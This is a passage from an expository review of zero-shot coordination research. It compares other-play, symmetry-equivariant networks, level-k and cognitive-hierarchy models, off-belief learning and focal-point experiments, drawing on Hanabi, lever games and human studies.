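One remedy is a rule that ranks the tied strategies. Treutlein and colleagues proved that other-play with such a tie-breaker is an optimal solution to the formal label-free coordination problem, provided the rule always selects a single strategy and its choices are equivalent under every numbering of the problem. The designers then earn the highest possible other-play score, which is 0.5 in the two-stage lever game.

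A tie-breaker could select "repeat" by favouring the plan whose actions are more alike from round to round. In the experiments, a random neural network scores the plans instead. Before scoring, the program renames the levers in order of appearance. A repeated match becomes "0, then 0" and a switch becomes "0, then 1", whichever lever came first, so the original labels can't affect the result.

To test this, Treutlein and colleagues trained 320 pairs of strategies on each of two games: the two-stage lever game and the asymmetric lever game, which is longer and gives the two agents different tasks. They divided the pairs for each game into 10 sets of 32. Each set represented one independent designer, who could choose among some or all of the strategies in that set. In the two-stage lever game, 51% of the pairs learned one plan and 49% learned the other. The table gives the average cross-play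 scores.

| Strategies each designer could choose from | Two-stage lever game | Asymmetric lever game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (other-play alone) | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 1.97 |

More candidates help because a designer can choose the preferred plan only if at least one training run has found it. With eight runs and two equally common plans, a designer misses the preferred one about once in 256 attempts.

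The method works as the theorem implies, but the plan it selects depends on chance. Treutlein and colleagues tried 20 random networks as tie-breakers, and only four selected "repeat", the plan they consider reasonable. Agents using any of the other 16 would coordinate perfectly with one another, but after every match they would fail to coordinate with a partner who repeated.

Even a sensible tie-breaker would not be enough in the asymmetric lever game. Two agents have three levers and play three rounds. In each of the first two rounds, they earn 1 if both pull lever 1 or both pull lever 2, and lose 1 otherwise. In the last round, only the first agent's choice matters, and the pair earns 1 if that agent pulls lever 3. Because the last round makes the agents distinguishable, a strategy can specify which agent switches levers after a miss in the first round and which one stays, which guarantees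 a match in the second. The best strategies therefore average 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other two, for a total of 2.

There are four of these, because either agent could be the one that moves after a miss, and the pair could repeat or switch after a match. In the most common type, which made up 44% of the training runs, the second agent moves after a miss and both repeat after a match. The other types each made up 16% to 21%. If two strangers disagree about who should move, either both move or neither does, and they miss again.

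Treutlein and colleagues prefer the strategy in which both agents choose at random after a miss. If the agents also repeat their choices after a match, this strategy averages 1.5, which is less than 2 but more than the 0.90 that separately trained other-play agents earned. Agents without a shared tie-breaker should therefore choose it, even though its official score is lower.

### Precedents without common labels

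Economists had worked on almost the same problem thirty years earlier. Haller and Crawford studied repeated coordination games, including ones in which partners have no common names for the actions. A player may use only an "attainable" strategy, which treats indistinguishable actions alike, and players in indistinguishable positions must use the same strategy. Partners then follow the best attainable strategy. These restrictions have the same effect as random relabelling in other-play.

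For three actions, Haller and Crawford derived a rule that leaves nothing to chance after the first round:

1. Choose each action with equal probability.
2. After a match, keep repeating the action.
3. After a miss, rule out both actions that the players have just used, move to the third and stay there.

If a match earns 1 and a miss earns 0, this rule earns an expected total of 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 over two rounds. It is the only optimal rule. After a miss, only one action remains unused, and after a match, the players can't tell the other two actions apart, so they can't coordinate on switching to the same one.

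According to Goyal and Janssen, games of this kind have several optimal rules when there are two, four, or six or more actions. With four, for example, a miss leaves two used actions and two unused ones, and the players do equally well if both choose at random from the used pair or both choose at random from the unused pair. Even the ten-lever game has more than one optimal rule if it lasts three rounds. If the players miss in the first round and then match on one of the two levers they have already used, they can both repeat it in the third round or both switch to the other used lever.

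This is the basis of Goyal and Janssen's objection that precedents help only players who already share a convention for interpreting them. Goyal and Janssen distinguish two ideas that Haller and Crawford treat as one. A player may work out a plan that would be best for both and carry out their own part, or the players may choose such a plan collectively. Both lead to the same play if the best plan is unique, as it is with three actions. If several plans tie, each player can carry out their part of a different one. To prevent this, the players need a higher-level convention for choosing among optimal rules. Treutlein and colleagues' random network is such a convention, and Goyal and Janssen would say that the players must still coordinate on using it.

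Goyal and Janssen add a difficulty adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose one player calls the actions TOP and BOTTOM. The other uses the word TOTTOM, which refers to TOP until a certain date and to BOTTOM afterwards. If they match just before that date and both decide to "do the same again", they will fail to match, and each may accuse the other of having changed. So even the three-action rule requires the players to agree on what counts as the same action over time. The label-free coordination game excludes such languages because it renames each action once for the whole game. This seems a reasonable assumption for agents that act in the same physical world, but the players must still share it.

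A small conflict of interest can remove the tie. Bhaskar considers two players who succeed only if they take different roles, one of which is more attractive. For example, the better role gives a payoff of 2, the other gives 1, and both players get 0 if they choose the same role. They play twice and, if they succeed the first time, can either keep their roles or swap them.

If the players are going to keep their first-round roles, the better role is worth 4 in total and the other is worth 2, so each player tries for the better role about 71% of the time and they succeed in the first round only 41% of the time. If they are going to swap, both roles are worth 3 in total, so they choose evenly and succeed half the time. Each player averages 1.83 with swapping and 1.62 with keeping, so swapping is the only optimal convention.

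If both roles had the same payoff, the two conventions would tie again. The result also doesn't support a general habit of repeating whatever worked, since here the players do better by switching roles. Bhaskar also found that the tie returns when the game never ends and the players are patient enough, because they can then remove the conflict completely in many different ways.

People don't always find an optimal rule, even when only one exists. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited both the difficulty of the task and the information available to players. Irrelevant information and more complicated tasks hindered learning. Designers may therefore be assuming too much if their agent relies on a human partner to work out the three-action rule.

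### Building symmetry into the network

Other-play encourages agents to respect symmetries but doesn't ensure that they do. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built respect for symmetries into the network. A strategy is equivariant if relabelling what the agent sees relabels its actions in the same way. In Hanabi, an equivariant agent that would hint red in one position must hint blue in the same position with red and blue swapped.

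Their method turns any strategy π into an equivariant one by averaging over a set G of symmetries:

S(π)(a | τ) = (1/|G|) Σ_g π(g(a) | g(τ)).

Here τ is the agent's history and a is a possible action. The program runs the network on every recoloured version of the history, translates the outputs back into the original colours and averages them. If two strategies differ only by a relabelling in G, this procedure gives the same result for both, so agents that use them no longer conflict. Applying two relabellings from G in a row must give another relabelling in G.

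The averaging also works on agents that have finished training. Muglich and colleagues applied it to several kinds of Hanabi agent, using 10 of the 120 colour symmetries.

| Existing agents | Cross-play before averaging | Cross-play after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning, a simpler self-play method | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| SAD with other-play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning, which limits how agents interpret one another's moves | 23.77 | 23.89 |

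Every group improved, including the other-play agents, which had trained with all 120 symmetries but evidently had not fully learned them. New agents that trained with the same 10 symmetries and then used the averaging scored 16.08. The gains were modest, and most groups still scored far below their self-play scores even after being made fully equivariant to these 10 symmetries. Equivariance alone does not ensure good play, since an agent that picks every action at random is also equivariant. If a network behaves very differently under each recolouring, averaging its outputs brings it closer to random play, which may be why SAD gained so little.

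*High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* points to another route to equivariance, through strategies that keep their choices fairly random.

### Discovering symmetries

All the methods so far, except the entropy method, need someone to supply the game's symmetries. This is easy for Hanabi, but Treutlein and colleagues note that finding symmetries is in general as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and links have the same structure. If the designer overlooks a symmetry, the agents can still form conventions around it.

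In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) proposed learning a broader class of relabellings from play. An expected return symmetry turns every optimal self-play strategy into another optimal one, even if it changes the rules of the problem. The definition covers strategies that occasionally try inferior actions, so that it also constrains relabellings in situations that perfect play never reaches. In one small example, matching on one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, while matching on the other gives nothing at first but the same total by the end. Swapping the actions changes when the reward arrives, so the swap is an expected return symmetry but not an ordinary one.

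A broader class of transformations makes an agent prepare for more kinds of partner, which is useful only up to a point. If the class contains only the transformation that changes nothing, other-play becomes self-play. If it contains every possible way of exchanging one strategy for another, the agent prepares for a partner that acts at random. Expected return symmetries fall in between, because they produce only partners that would do well with a copy of themselves.

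In the Hanabi experiment, five agents trained separately and then played together. Each agent first trained six self-play strategies. It then took 64 random swaps of two actions, learned a matching relabelling of observations for each swap, and kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score. Finally, it trained by other-play with those 11.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
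|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| Other-play with the 120 colour symmetries | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| Other-play with 11 learned symmetries | 23.74 | 21.64 |

The underlying learning method was different from SAD, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020. The improvement within the experiment is still very large, and the agents achieved it without being told that colours are interchangeable.

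The results in OvercookedV2 are much weaker. Cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between them narrowed mainly because the agents did much worse with their own partners. Muglich and colleagues emphasise the smaller gap, but the low scores would matter more to a designer who wants agents that can deliver soup.

Treating more things as interchangeable can also discard useful information. In the example with early and late rewards, two strangers could both follow the rule "take the reward that comes first", which needs no labels. An agent that regards the two actions as equivalent can't use that rule.

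The learned symmetries do not resolve the two-stage lever game either. "Repeat" and "switch" are different ways of using the past, and the renamings of levers or observations that Muglich and colleagues allow cannot turn one into the other. In the three-lever version, where the optimal rule is unique, all five of their agents recovered exactly the six possible rearrangements of the levers.

If a problem has no symmetries, other-play is the same as self-play and does not protect against arbitrary conventions. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) therefore gives agents an additional signal, shared attention, which comes from the episode they are playing and can help them coordinate even without symmetries.

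## Allowing for partners who reason a limited number of steps

Other-play suits a partner whose designer has thought through the whole problem in the same way. A person, or a program that wasn't designed to play with strangers, may reason only a step or two. Economists have used experiments to model such players, and AI researchers have based training methods on those models.

### Level-k reasoning

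In a level-k model, each player has a level, which is the number of steps they reason. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and, in most versions, picks every action with equal probability. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on:

a⁽ᵏ⁾ = BR(a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾),

where a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the action of a level-k player and BR means "best response to". Everyone above level 0 is rational, but holds a correct belief only if the partner happens to be exactly one level lower.

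Aumann's game of chicken shows how this can go wrong. A level-0 driver gives way half the time, and the best response is to give way, so a level-1 driver does. A level-2 driver expects this and keeps going, and a level-3 driver gives way again. A level-1 driver and a level-2 driver pass safely, but two level-2 drivers crash because each is sure that the other will give way. If all designers built level-2 agents, they would get this crash, the worst possible result, whenever their agents met.

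Much of the evidence that people reason this way comes from guessing games. In an experiment by Rosemarie Nagel, 15 to 18 people each guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to some fraction of the average guess. With a fraction of 2/3, the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. Level-0 players average 50, so level 1 guesses about 33, level 2 about 22 and level 3 about 15. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) report in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* that none of Nagel's subjects began with the equilibrium guess and that the guesses clustered around the numbers for levels 1 to 3.

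People who delete a few rounds of dominated guesses and then treat the rest as equally likely would choose the same numbers. Costa-Gomes and Crawford therefore designed 16 two-player games that separate these explanations. Each player has a lower limit, an upper limit and a target, and earns more the closer their guess is to the target times their partner's guess. Suppose Ann must guess between 100 and 500 with a target of 0.7, and Bob between 300 and 900 with a target of 1.3. At level 1, Ann expects Bob to guess the middle of his range, 600, so she guesses 420. At level 2, she expects Bob to guess 1.3 × 300 = 390, so she guesses 273. She guesses 382 at level 3 and 210 in equilibrium. A person's guesses over 16 such games can help identify how they reason.

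The 88 subjects in the main part of the experiment changed partners for every game and got no feedback, so they couldn't learn from earlier games. Forty-three of them each made almost exactly the guess that a single rule prescribes in at least seven of the games. Of these, 20 matched level 1, 12 matched level 2, three matched level 3 and eight matched equilibrium. This is unlikely to be luck, since each guess could take at least 200 values. After adding data on which limits and targets people looked up, Costa-Gomes and Crawford assigned 44 subjects to levels 1 to 3 and left 33 unclassified. Level-k therefore describes about half of these people well, but gives a designer little information about many of the others.

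### Mixtures of levels

It is odd for a level-2 player to think that everyone else is at level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that players expect a mixture of the levels below their own. The proportion of people who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. Someone who takes k steps knows the relative numbers of people who take fewer, but overlooks anyone who takes as many or more. Their belief about the proportion who take h steps, for h below k, is

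gₖ(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)].

If τ is 1.5, about 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one and 25% take two. A two-step player thinks 40% of the others take no steps and 60% take one. In the guessing game with a fraction of 2/3, that player expects an average of 40 and guesses about 27, compared with 22 for a level-2 player.

Camerer and colleagues found that values of τ between 1 and 2 explained results from nearly 100 games. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a one-step player hunts hare, which is the best response to a uniform prior, and so does everyone who reasons further. With τ at 1.5, the model predicts that 89% of people hunt hare. This fits the finding that people tend to pick the risk-dominant action in such games.

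The model also explains why larger groups find it harder to take a risk together. Suppose the risky choice pays 1 if everyone makes it and 0 otherwise, while the safe choice always pays 0.4. A one-step player with a single partner expects the partner to take the risk half the time, so the risky choice is better on average. With two partners, the chance that both take the risk falls to a quarter, so the safe choice is better.

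Limited reasoning can even help when players need to do different things. When people decide at the same moment whether to enter a market with room for only some of them, the number who enter is usually close to the number the market can hold. Daniel Kahneman wrote that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic". In the cognitive hierarchy model, people who reason more steps take the places left open by those who reason fewer, almost as if they moved later. This works only if people reason different numbers of steps, so it doesn't help copies of one agent, which all reason the same number.

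An average of 1.5 steps may describe a particular partner badly. In guessing games, Camerer and colleagues estimated an average of 3.7 steps for game theorists and 0.1 or fewer for one group of community college students. The estimate was about twice as high when the prize was four times as large. In three other games, many people chose an equilibrium strategy that no number of steps leads to, and the model fit best on the assumption that everyone chose at random.

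### Noisy choices

People also make mistakes. In the model of McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, players choose better actions more often but not always, and they allow for the fact that others do the same. In the most common version, called logit, a player chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(λu(a)) / Σ_b exp(λu(b)),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, given how the other players actually behave. The precision λ is 0 for a player who chooses at random, and the choices approach a best response as it rises. In a quantal response equilibrium, all the players' probabilities are noisy responses of this kind to one another. Level-k players choose perfectly given mistaken beliefs, while these players choose imperfectly given correct beliefs.

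In the stag hunt, the probability p of hunting stag must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(4p − 3))).

With a precision of 1, a player facing a random partner hunts stag 27% of the time. A partner who expects this hunts stag 13% of the time, and the response to that is 8%. The process settles at about 6%, the only equilibrium at this precision. Each player's doubt adds to the other's, so a moderate amount of noise is enough to eliminate the equilibrium in which both hunt stag. When both players are very precise, there are equilibria close to both of the exact ones. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost all games, reducing the noise to zero selects a single Nash equilibrium, which in this game is for both to hunt hare.

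Researchers often combine the two ideas by giving players both a level and a precision. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) uses 93,460 human decisions to compare a model that keeps both fixed with neural versions that adjust them to each game. The comparison matters for an agent that plays with people because a partner who reasons well in one game may reason poorly in another.

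None of the models leads players to the odd lever from a uniform starting point. A level-1 player starts from the uniform prior, so they pick one of the nine levers that pay 1. A level-2 player expects this and does the same, as does every player above. In a cognitive hierarchy, only level-0 players pull the odd lever, so higher-level players think it less likely than 10%. In the logit model, if players treat the nine alike and the noise gradually shrinks, the probability of pulling the odd lever falls from 10% towards zero. In all three models, players end up choosing among the nine at random and score 0.11 on average. If level-0 players instead pulled the odd lever 12% of the time, every higher level would choose it.

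### How many steps language models take

Language models can reason through more steps than most people do. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, cite replications of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games in which models tuned for reasoning played near level 3, while people averaged below level 2. *CHBench* (2025) fits level-k and Poisson models with up to four levels to language models' choices.

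Zhang and Sarkar doubt some of the earlier tests because models may have memorised well-known games and because different levels sometimes choose the same action. If two players divide a pool of items, for example, the best response to any claim is to claim everything else, so a level-2 player claims the same items as a level-0 player. They therefore built games in which at least levels 0 to 9 all choose different actions. In one, five players sit in a ring and each names a number from 1 to 20. Players earn their number, plus 10 for naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbour or 3 for naming exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. If level 0 names 20, the next levels name 17, 14, 11, 18, 15 and so on, so a model can't get them all right by always subtracting 3.

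Four models played these games against opponents at levels 0 to 9. When the instructions described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%. It calculated individual best responses correctly but usually stopped one step early.

The models did worse when they had to work out the opponent's level from 30 of its past actions, which included some noise. With the most informative samples, they still scored 80% to 91% in one game, but 10% to 18% in an auction and under 3% in a bargaining game.

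The bargaining result may partly reflect how the test is scored. Each player demands a number from 1 to 20, and both get their demands if the total is at most 20. Otherwise the lower demander gets 80% of their demand and the other gets nothing. A level-2 opponent in this test aims for 18 but demands it only about 43% of the time, and nearly all its other demands are lower. The test counts 17 as the right reply, but 17 earns an average of 5.8, while 14 earns about 10.0 because it undercuts most of the lower demands too. A model that responded well to the variation in the opponent's demands would therefore fail the test. But the results in the other games suggest that these models were better at reasoning from a known level than at recognising one, which is a limitation when an agent meets a stranger whose level it hasn't been told.

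### Off-belief learning

A level-k agent uses one belief about its partner for two purposes: to interpret what the partner has done and to predict what the partner will do next. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, separated the two. Their agent interprets past actions as if a fixed policy π₀ had taken them, and plans as if everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. It values a situation at

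V(τⁱ) = E[ V^{π₁}(τ) ], with τ drawn from B_{π₀}(τⁱ).

Here τⁱ is everything agent i has seen and done, and τ is the full course of the game, including what is hidden from the agent. B_{π₀} gives the probabilities of the hidden part assuming everyone has followed π₀ so far, and V^{π₁} is the expected reward if everyone follows π₁ afterwards. The agent values each possible action in the same way and chooses among them by the logit rule.

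Suppose π₀ picks actions at random, and a partner in Hanabi hints that a card is green. A random player would be just as likely to give this hint if the card were useless, so the agent learns that the card is green and nothing more. In self-play, "green" could come to mean "play this card" or "discard your oldest card", but here the hint can't acquire a hidden meaning. Agents still learn to give hints, because they expect their partner to use the information well. Hu and colleagues call such a policy grounded.

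They introduced the Cat & Dog game to show the difference from level-k. In their version, Alice can also quit for 1 point, and Bob can quit for 0.5 instead of naming the animal. An off-belief pair reasons as follows:

1. If Bob sees only the light, he reflects that a random Alice would switch it on as often for a cat as for a dog. Naming an animal is worth 0 on average, so he quits for 0.5.
2. If the wall is gone, Bob sees the animal and earns 10.
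3. Alice therefore values the light at 0.5, quitting at 1 and removing the wall at 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the wall.

A level-1 Alice expects Bob to act at random even after he has seen the animal. Removing the wall would then lose her about 4.8 points on average, so she quits for 1 point. In the experiments, agents trained separately with off-belief learning earned 5 points together. Agents trained with a cognitive hierarchy quit at level 1 and settled on arbitrary codes for the light at higher levels.

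Off-belief learning also gives a unique result in games where players take turns. On the last turn, π₀ fixes the agent's beliefs about what is hidden, so every action has a definite value, and the logit rule turns those values into definite probabilities even if two actions tie. This makes the action values on the previous turn definite too, and so on back to the first turn. In self-play, an agent's beliefs depend on its partner's policy, which depends on the partner's beliefs about the agent, so many different conventions can be self-consistent.

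The proof fails when players move at the same time. With two equal levers and a single choice, there are no earlier moves to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest putting the moves in order and hiding the first move from the second player. In the ten-lever game, the second player then assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, and chooses evenly among the nine levers with a payoff of 1. The first player's best response is also to choose among those nine. This solution is unique, but its average score is only 0.11.

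### Adding levels in Hanabi

A grounded agent misses information in a sensible partner's actions. Hu and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, using the level-1 policy as the new π₀ to train level 2, and so on. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner has been sharing useful facts and avoiding bad moves. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Two agents of the same level score at least as well together as two agents of the level below, apart from a small loss due to the logit noise.

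Nobody can calculate the beliefs exactly in a game as large as Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues first train a neural network to predict a player's hidden cards in games played by π₀. During training, the new agent repeatedly samples a possible hand from this network, tries its action in a simulated game with that hand, and learns from how the game continues.

They tested the agents with each other and with three unfamiliar bots. Rank Bot is an other-play agent that mostly hints ranks, Colour Bot mostly hints colours, and Clone Bot imitates human play in records from an online board game site.

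| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | With Rank Bot | With Colour Bot | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

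The level 1 agents read nothing into each other's hints, yet they scored almost 21 points, which is remarkable. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. The gap of about 3 points between levels 1 and 4 roughly measures how much they lose by ignoring everything else a partner's actions reveal.

Adding levels of reasoning doesn't help with every partner. From level 2 to level 4, the score with Colour Bot rose by 3 points while the score with Rank Bot fell by 1.5. In three-player Hanabi, level 2 did best with Clone Bot. Each added level brings back some conventions, which an unfamiliar partner may not share.

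### Training all the levels at once

Plain level-k training needs no imagined games, but it had worked poorly in Hanabi. When Hu and colleagues developed other-play in 2020, they also tried level-k and cognitive hierarchy training, and neither gave high cross-play scores. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues found that the order of training caused much of the problem. The usual method trains one level, freezes it and then trains the next. Cui and colleagues instead trained five levels at the same time, with each learning to play with the current version of the level below.

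| Training order | Level 5 with its own level 4 | Level 5 with another run's level 4 | Cross-play at level 5 | Level 5 with Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level after another | 22.77 | 17.04 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| All levels at once | 23.47 | 23.16 | 22.14 | 15.86 |

An agent that trains with a frozen partner can adapt to that partner's peculiarities, including accidental signals. When such an agent played with a level-4 agent from another run, the pair lost all their lives in about 20% of games, compared with 0.4% when the level-4 agent came from its own run. After simultaneous training the figure was 0.6%. A partner that is still learning starts out nearly random and keeps changing, so the agent experiences more situations, can't rely on any one habit, and has to depend more on the facts in the hints.

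Cui and colleagues then trained another agent as a best response to a mixture of all the levels, weighted towards the highest. It scored 23.29 in cross-play and 16.59 with Clone Bot. Off-belief learning scored 23.76 and 16.00 in the same comparison. The new agent's lead with Clone Bot isn't convincing, because Hu and colleagues had measured off-belief learning at 16.76 with a bot of the same kind. A better argument for the method is that it reaches similar scores with simpler training.

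Clone Bot is also only a stand-in for people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduces stand-ins that combine imitation with further training. They play better than bots that only imitate, and still behave much like people. Other researchers can test against them, whereas earlier bots of this kind and their data were not public.

### Estimating how rational a partner is

An agent can judge how well its partner is playing instead of fixing a level beforehand. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) introduces an agent called Albatross that does this with the logit model. One network learns to play the logit equilibrium at every precision from random to nearly perfect, and a second then learns to respond well to a partner of any given precision.

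During a game, Albatross looks for the precision λ that makes the partner's actions so far most likely. It maximises

l(λ) = Σₖ [ λuₖ(aₖ) − ln Σ_b exp(λuₖ(b)) ],

where aₖ is the action the partner took at step k and uₖ(b) is the value of each action b available at that step. This function has a single peak, so a simple search finds it. If a partner keeps choosing between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, and takes the better one nine times in ten, the estimate is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the partner takes it six times in ten, the estimate is about 0.4.

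In one Overcooked kitchen, the partner stands closer to where the finished soup has to go. If Albatross estimates that the partner's precision is high, it leaves the soup to the partner and starts the next one. If the estimate is low, it fetches a dish and serves the soup itself. With a partner trained to imitate people, Albatross beat the other methods in four of five kitchens and averaged 37.6% more reward than the previous best. It did not win in the kitchen where neither cook can make soup alone and Albatross therefore can't take over the partner's work.

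The estimate takes about 20 to 30 steps to settle. That is short in a 400-step Overcooked game, but it makes the estimate useless in a single encounter such as the lever game. Small errors in the estimate barely hurt performance, but greatly overestimating the partner's rationality hurts it a lot. Mahlau and colleagues define good play as the equilibrium that their first network happened to learn. A skilled partner who follows a different convention could therefore look clumsy, because a single number for rationality can't distinguish mistakes from a different plan.

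### The choice of the lowest level

Every higher level depends on level 0, and the reasons for making level 0 uniform are partly practical. Camerer and colleagues call it a placeholder. It gives every action some probability, so one unexpected choice in the data can't rule out the whole model. Cui and colleagues argue that a random level 0 also suits play between strangers, because it sends no signals and doesn't favour any label. If everyone knows the same level 0, all the levels above should in principle follow from it. In their own experiments, however, training the levels one after another from the same random start produced agents that often failed when they played together.

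Off-belief learning is less sensitive to this choice. In a turn-based game where players see each other's moves, any π₀ that ignores private information leads to the same level-1 policy. In Cat & Dog, for example, Bob infers nothing from the light as long as π₀ doesn't depend on which animal Alice sees, whether π₀ favours turning the light on or leaving it off. In a cognitive hierarchy, the choice of level 0 can change the result even in these games, because a level-1 player also expects its partner to keep playing the level-0 strategy. When moves are hidden, off-belief learning can also depend on π₀. In the lever game with ordered moves, a π₀ that pulls the odd lever 12% of the time leads both players to that lever, while the uniform π₀ leads them away from it. Designers would have to agree on a π₀ that already leans towards the right lever.

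They would also have to agree on how much meaning to read into a partner's actions. A grounded Bob in Cat & Dog ignores the light even if Alice has a code that most people would guess, so he quits for 0.5 when he could have earned 10. Higher levels recover only the meanings that follow from sensible play one level down. Since a grounded Alice never uses the light to signal, even a higher-level Bob learns nothing about the animal from it.

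The method also requires a good simulator and a belief network trained for every level. For the card game Yokai, played with nine cards, Chirra and colleagues report cross-play scores of 2.8 for level-4 off-belief learning, 4.8 for other-play and 7.3 for programs written by GPT-6 Astra. The off-belief agents scored only 4.5 even with their own partners, so much of their weakness was in playing the game itself.

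## Using options that stand out to everyone

Two people who will win a prize if they name the same side of a coin usually both say heads. A match on tails is worth just as much, so the payoffs give them no reason to prefer heads, and agents trained with other-play would have to choose at random. People do better because they also know that "heads" comes first in the phrase "heads or tails", and each can expect the other to know it. Heads is a focal point in Schelling's sense, and players can coordinate on it as long as it stands out to all of them.

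### Experiments with people

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested Schelling's idea by putting the same kind of question to people in two conditions. Some could give any valid answer. Others earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as a partner they could not talk to. The measure of success is how often two people drawn at random from a group agree. If N people answer and mᵣ of them give answer r, this match rate is

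Σᵣ mᵣ(mᵣ − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

In a large group where 60% give one answer and 40% another, it is about 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.

People with no reason to match still sometimes give the same answer because they share habits, which Mehta and colleagues call primary salience. Mehta and colleagues found that people agreed more often when they were rewarded for matching, so shared habits were only part of the explanation, and people must also have been thinking about their partner. They may have given the answer they expected others to give out of habit (secondary salience), or looked for an answer that would make a good meeting point even if few people would give it otherwise (Schelling salience).

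In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) adapted this design for 301 people in the United States, who each answered 12 questions. Pairs of participants gave the same answer 14% of the time when any answer would do and 31% when they earned a bonus for matching. The table gives the most common answer to five of the questions.

| Name any... | Any answer will do | Bonus for matching |
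|---|---|---|
| Letter | A (42%) | A (73%) |
| Flower | Rose (49%) | Rose (84%) |
| City | Paris (14%) | New York (50%) |
| Month | April (12%) | November (36%) |
| Positive number | 2 (20%) | 2 (33%) |

The experiment took place on 24 November, which probably explains why so many people chose November. A focal point can depend on the date, and a partner who answered in May might well not have chosen the same month.

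These questions involve no conflict of interest. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) added a very small one in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. In one game, each player imagines being matched with a University of Chicago student and having to choose the same building, either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building across the street. In the equal version, each gets $100 if they meet at either building. In the unequal version, player 1 gets $100 and player 2 gets $110 if they meet at the Sears Tower, and the amounts are reversed at the AT&T Building. Students also played for real money by choosing X or Y, earning $5 each for matching in the equal version, or $5 and $6 in the unequal one.

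When the payoffs were equal, players often coordinated on the better-known label, the Sears Tower. When the payoffs were slightly unequal, the label lost much of its effect and players often failed to coordinate, even though the Sears Tower was just as famous and they still earned nothing if their choices didn't match.

If players ignore the labels in the $5 and $6 game, game theory predicts that they will match just under half the time. In the equilibrium where both randomise, player 1 chooses X with probability 5/11 and player 2 with probability 6/11, so they match with probability 60/121. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* found match rates close to this kind of prediction when payoffs were unequal, and raising the stakes did not change them. When payoffs were equal, higher stakes made people more likely to choose the salient label. People with more to gain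 evidently try harder to use a focal point, but the extra effort doesn't help when their interests conflict.

### How people find the same answer

Level-k reasoning is one explanation, if level-0 players tend to choose whatever stands out instead of choosing each option with equal probability. Level-1 players then pick the salient option because level-0 players favour it, and players at each higher level pick it because those one level below do.

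The same model can explain why small conflicts of interest disrupt coordination so much. Suppose level-0 players follow the label when payoffs are equal but choose the option that pays them more when payoffs differ. In the $5 and $6 game, a level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to choose X, so chooses X. A level-1 player 2 expects player 1 to choose Y, so chooses Y. Each gives way to the other, so they fail to match. Two level-2 players each expect the other to give way, so both choose their own favourite and also fail to match. A level-1 player and a level-2 player do match, but only because they reason at different levels.

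The answers about cities fit this account less well. Someone who knew which city Americans most often name out of habit would say Paris. Half of those trying to match said New York, so they either misjudged other people's habits or followed some other rule.

The economist Michael Bacharach studied how players describe their options to themselves. In his variable frame theory, players can act only on features they have noticed, and they aren't sure what their partner has noticed. For example, two people might have to choose the same block out of ten. Everyone sees that two are red and eight are blue. One of the blue blocks also has a wavy grain, which each person notices with probability v.

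If both always pick a red block at random, they match half the time. Now suppose that people who notice the grain choose the wavy block. Someone who has noticed it then matches with probability v, so the grain seems the better clue once v is above 1/2. But the pair always misses when only one of them has noticed. Over all cases, they match with probability

v² + (1 − v)²/2,

which is better than 1/2 only if v is above 2/3. A good focal point has to be rare among the options, but also obvious enough that the partner will probably have seen it.

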